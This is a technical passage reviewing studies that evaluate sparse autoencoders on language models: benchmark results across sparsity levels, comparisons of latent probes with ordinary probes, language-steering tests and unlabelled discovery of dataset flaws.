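The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues compares autoencoders with different L0 values on several tasks that involve picking out or changing a small number of latents. It covers seven autoencoder designs: the five described earlier, Matryoshka, and a variant of the ReLU design called p-annealing. For each design and width, they aimed for six L0 values from 20 to 640, though some autoencoders ended up as high as about 1,000. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The main results are for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma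 2 2B.

| Task | What a good result requires | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents predict a labelled concept | Moderate, with small differences |
| Attribute editing (RAVEL) | An edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | Above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting a few latents harms the detection of one class only | Above 400 |
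| Unlearning | The model loses knowledge of one subject and keeps the rest | None named |

**Sparse probing** used 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a document or the topic of a news article. The experimenters picked latents by how much their average activity differed between the two classes.

Scores fell within a narrow range, so this task is only weak evidence about which L0 is best. A moderate L0 sometimes did best, which is consistent with the peak near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. Absorption and mixing probably make single latents less reliable at a very low L0. At a very high L0, a concept may be spread over several latents, so any one of them predicts it less well. The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's design. With a single latent, ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 scored highest.

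**RAVEL** is the editing test from the earlier example, in which Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French. The experimenters use 7,000 training examples to learn which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then test the edits on 3,000 others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse codes do worse because they pack several concepts into each active latent. If one latent stands for both "in France" and "French-speaking", no choice of latents can change the country without changing the language.

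Reconstruction error may also contribute. In their other tests that delete latents, the experimenters added the reconstruction error back so that only the deletion affected the result. They skipped this step in RAVEL because adding the error back often lowered the score by about 0.02. A sparser autoencoder therefore also gives the model a less accurate activation vector there, which could disturb facts that the edit was supposed to preserve.

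**Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Suppose that every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will partly rely on gender to predict profession. The experimenters delete the latents most closely connected with gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on data that include female professors and male nurses. The score is

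(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained on the intended concept. If deletion raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the best possible figure is 95%, the score is 0.5.

A moderate L0 makes sense here because gender may be spread over more than 20 latents when L0 is very high, and may share latents with profession when L0 is very low.

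**Targeted probe perturbation** makes that explanation less convincing. It also deletes a small set of latents, but its data have several classes with no built-in correlation between them. Ideally, accuracy falls sharply for the targeted class and changes little for the others. If it falls by 25 percentage points for accountants and by 2 points for other professions, the score is 0.23.

This score was highest at an L0 above 400, even though the number of deleted latents was the same. Karvonen and colleagues call this unexpected, and their suggestion about packed concepts doesn't explain why such similar tasks work best at different levels of sparsity. The score also has a weakness as a measure of learned features. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B scored higher than those trained on the real model in a separate test. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing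 these scores between models, because the classifiers for the random copy started from a much lower accuracy. The autoencoders for the trained model were clearly better on sparse probing.

**Unlearning** removes dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The experimenters find latents that fire often on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set them to large negative values whenever they fire. They report the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology questions among the settings that keep at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions.

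A high L0 probably leaves fewer latents to choose from in this test, because the procedure excludes any latent that fires on more than 0.1% of Wikipedia tokens, or 1% in a looser version. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the average firing rate is 0.03% at an L0 of 20 and 0.98% at an L0 of 640, which is above the strict limit and just below the loose one. Some latents will still qualify at the higher L0 because firing rates are very unequal.

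The layer matters at least as much as the level of sparsity. With Google's public autoencoders, unlearning scores were close to zero at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, regardless of dictionary width. Gemma 2 2B also did too poorly on most of the available tests to have much to unlearn, so the main results come from a single test set.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a reasonable compromise. They argue that any combined score would need arbitrary weights, and they did not calculate the range from one. A higher L0 is probably better for editing facts, and a lower one could suit someone who mainly wants latents that are easy to describe. The range comes mostly from one layer of one model, and the tasks with labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns in the smaller Pythia-160M.

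An autoencoder's design can matter as much as its L0. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures at L0 values of about 40 to 200, leading by 30–40% on some, but they often lost this advantage above 200. Widening the dictionary made most other designs worse at removing spurious correlations, possibly because a wider dictionary splits concepts into more latents.

### Probes on latents and on raw activations

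These comparisons show only which autoencoders are better than others, not whether an autoencoder is the right tool. Karvonen and colleagues note that methods without one do better on several of the tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. To build each latent probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activation vector, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

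The study compared two imaginary researchers. One can choose only among the ordinary methods, while the other can also choose latent probes. Both pick whichever method does best on validation data and then measure its AUC on new examples. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The second researcher picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Having latent probes as an extra option therefore didn't help, even though they sometimes scored best on the validation data.

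Latents might be more useful when data are poor, because a short list of meaningful candidates should make a probe less likely to learn noise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested four such conditions:

- training sets with as few as two examples
- classes as unequal as 5% and 95%
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test examples that differed from the training data, such as translated text (eight datasets)

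Latent probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. With the translated and altered texts, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

For example, one latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it mainly detected English wording rather than the concept its description suggested.

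These probes worked better with a higher L0, and Kantamneni and colleagues used the densest autoencoder available at each of three widths. This differs from the benchmark's result for one or a few latents, probably because a probe with 128 latents can combine the latents across which a denser code spreads a concept. The best L0 therefore depends partly on how many latents a method can use.

Their results also show how a weak baseline can make latents look useful. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for latent probes that used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the options:

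| Latent probe | Ordinary methods | Datasets on which latents won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest activity in the text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token, or a probe that learns which tokens to use | 8.7% |

The paper reports 60 datasets for this test, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If there were 46, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% would be a difference of only five datasets. Latents still lost on most datasets in every comparison.

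Hostility to autoencoders probably doesn't explain the result, since the paper's senior author, Neel Nanda, also helped develop BatchTopK. The result also makes sense because an autoencoder computes its latents from the activation vector, so a probe on the full vector already has access to all the information in them. Latents can help only by making the right concepts easier to find, and ordinary methods seem to find those well enough when labels are available.

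### Steering a model's language

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it writes. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and for each target language the model receives all 2,240 questions. One score is the share of answers in the target language, and another is how relevant the answers are. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

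| Method | Right language | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense direction | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Written instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Direction from an autoencoder | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The autoencoder method did worse mainly because it often failed to change the language. The two directions are more alike than you would expect from their names, so this result is weaker evidence against sparse codes than it seems.

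The dense method calculates the average activation vector for the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and adds the resulting direction to x. The autoencoder method does the same with average codes. Let δ be the difference between the average codes, α the steering strength, D the matrix of dictionary directions, and e the reconstruction error, which the method adds back. Leaving out constant offsets, the steered activation vector is

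D(c + αδ/‖δ‖) + e = x + αDδ/‖δ‖

because Dc + e is the original x. So this method also adds a fixed direction to x. Apart from its length, that direction differs from the dense one only by the average reconstruction error in the target language minus the average error in the source language. If the autoencoder saw little text in some languages, its dictionary may miss what distinguishes them. *CLaS-Bench* suggests both reconstruction error and gaps in the training data as causes, and the formula shows how they could be the same problem.

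The two directions also acted at different layers, the dense one at layer 20 and the autoencoder one at layer 25, although an autoencoder was available for layer 20. The strength used for the autoencoder direction is also uncertain, because the text describes 15 as the best value while the list of final settings gives 5. Choosing the best available layer for each method is reasonable in a practical contest, but the gap between 84.5 and 42.3 therefore doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone.

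This also doesn't test steering with a few readable latents, because although each code is sparse, δ is an average over millions of tokens and can have thousands of non-zero entries. *CLaS-Bench* cites work by Chou and colleagues in which changing a single latent switched the language with up to 90% success. The two figures aren't comparable, but they suggest that the choice of latents matters a great deal.

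The dense direction isn't always best. On Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model with no public autoencoder, a written instruction scored 90.2, compared with 83.1 for the dense direction.

### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 values. They scored interpretability with the benchmark's automated test. For steering, they amplified individual latents while the model answered simple instructions, and a language model judged whether each answer included the latent's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

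They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Over all 90 autoencoders, τ was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship changed with L0:

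| L0 | τ | Pairs in the same order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

Only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant, and it remains so after a correction for testing six levels. Interpretability scores may therefore be a useful guide to steering for sparse codes but not for dense ones. However, each row has only 15 autoencoders, from three language models. If one model is easier both to describe and to steer, τ will be positive even if interpretability makes no difference within any model.

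Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that steer well. They amplified each latent tenfold after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. Steering with the latents that caused the largest changes more than doubled every model's average score, which has a maximum of 2. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328. They kept the subset of latents that steered best for each autoencoder, which may exaggerate the gain.

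The interpretability score didn't predict this gain (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge even further among the latents that steer best. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they compared interpretability with the percentage improvement rather than the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first one's is 200%. An interpretable autoencoder could therefore have a smaller gain because it started higher.

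The selection results are more useful in practice. A latent's description is based on the inputs that make it fire, while steering depends on how it changes the output. A latent can fire on a clear set of inputs and still have almost no effect on the output, so anyone who wants to steer should measure that effect directly.

### Looking for something nobody has labelled

In most of these tests, the researcher knows the target in advance. The case for latents is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, because an ordinary probe needs examples of a concept to find it, while a dictionary contains thousands of candidates that a person can read through.

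Kantamneni and colleagues found two problems in their data this way. One dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar also fired on many sentences labelled as grammatical, and most of these contained errors. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, this single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations. This may be because a probe trained on wrong labels learns to reproduce them, and a single latent has little capacity to do so.

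The second dataset contains text written by people and text written by ChatGPT. One of the best latents for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation. This revealed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style.

Ordinary methods could find both problems. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences, and running the ChatGPT probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But Kantamneni and colleagues noticed both problems through latents first. They also point out that latents separate the useful information that an ordinary probe combines into one direction. Both examples still relied partly on existing labels, which the researchers used to choose which latents to examine.

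SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, relies less on labels. A person reads descriptions of the latents that a classifier uses and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task. For example, the person can stop a profession classifier from relying on gender by recognising and deleting its gender latents. Nobody has to label the gender of each example or suspect the problem beforehand. The benchmark's version of this test replaces the person with a probe trained on gender labels. This version is less work to run, but it no longer tests the situation in which latents have the clearest advantage.

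Marks and colleagues also automated the search for behaviours and found thousands of circuits without choosing the behaviours by hand. This shows that unlabelled discovery is possible on a large scale, though someone still has to decide which circuits matter.

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found relatively few cases in which autoencoders had helped with a realistic task. In one, Smith and Brinkmann used latents to find unwanted features in a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. An auditor would want to do something similar, but this is a single example.

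Searching without labels also produces false leads. If an auditor compares 65,536 latents on two collections of text that don't really differ, about 655 will pass a test at the 1% level by chance. Ranking the latents by effect size and testing the highest-ranked ones on new text would remove most of these.

In an audit, a low L0 gives the auditor fewer active latents to read in each text, but absorption makes it more likely that a relevant latent fails to activate. One solution is to use a sparse code to find a suspicious pattern, collect examples of it, and train an ordinary probe on those examples to look for cases the latent missed.
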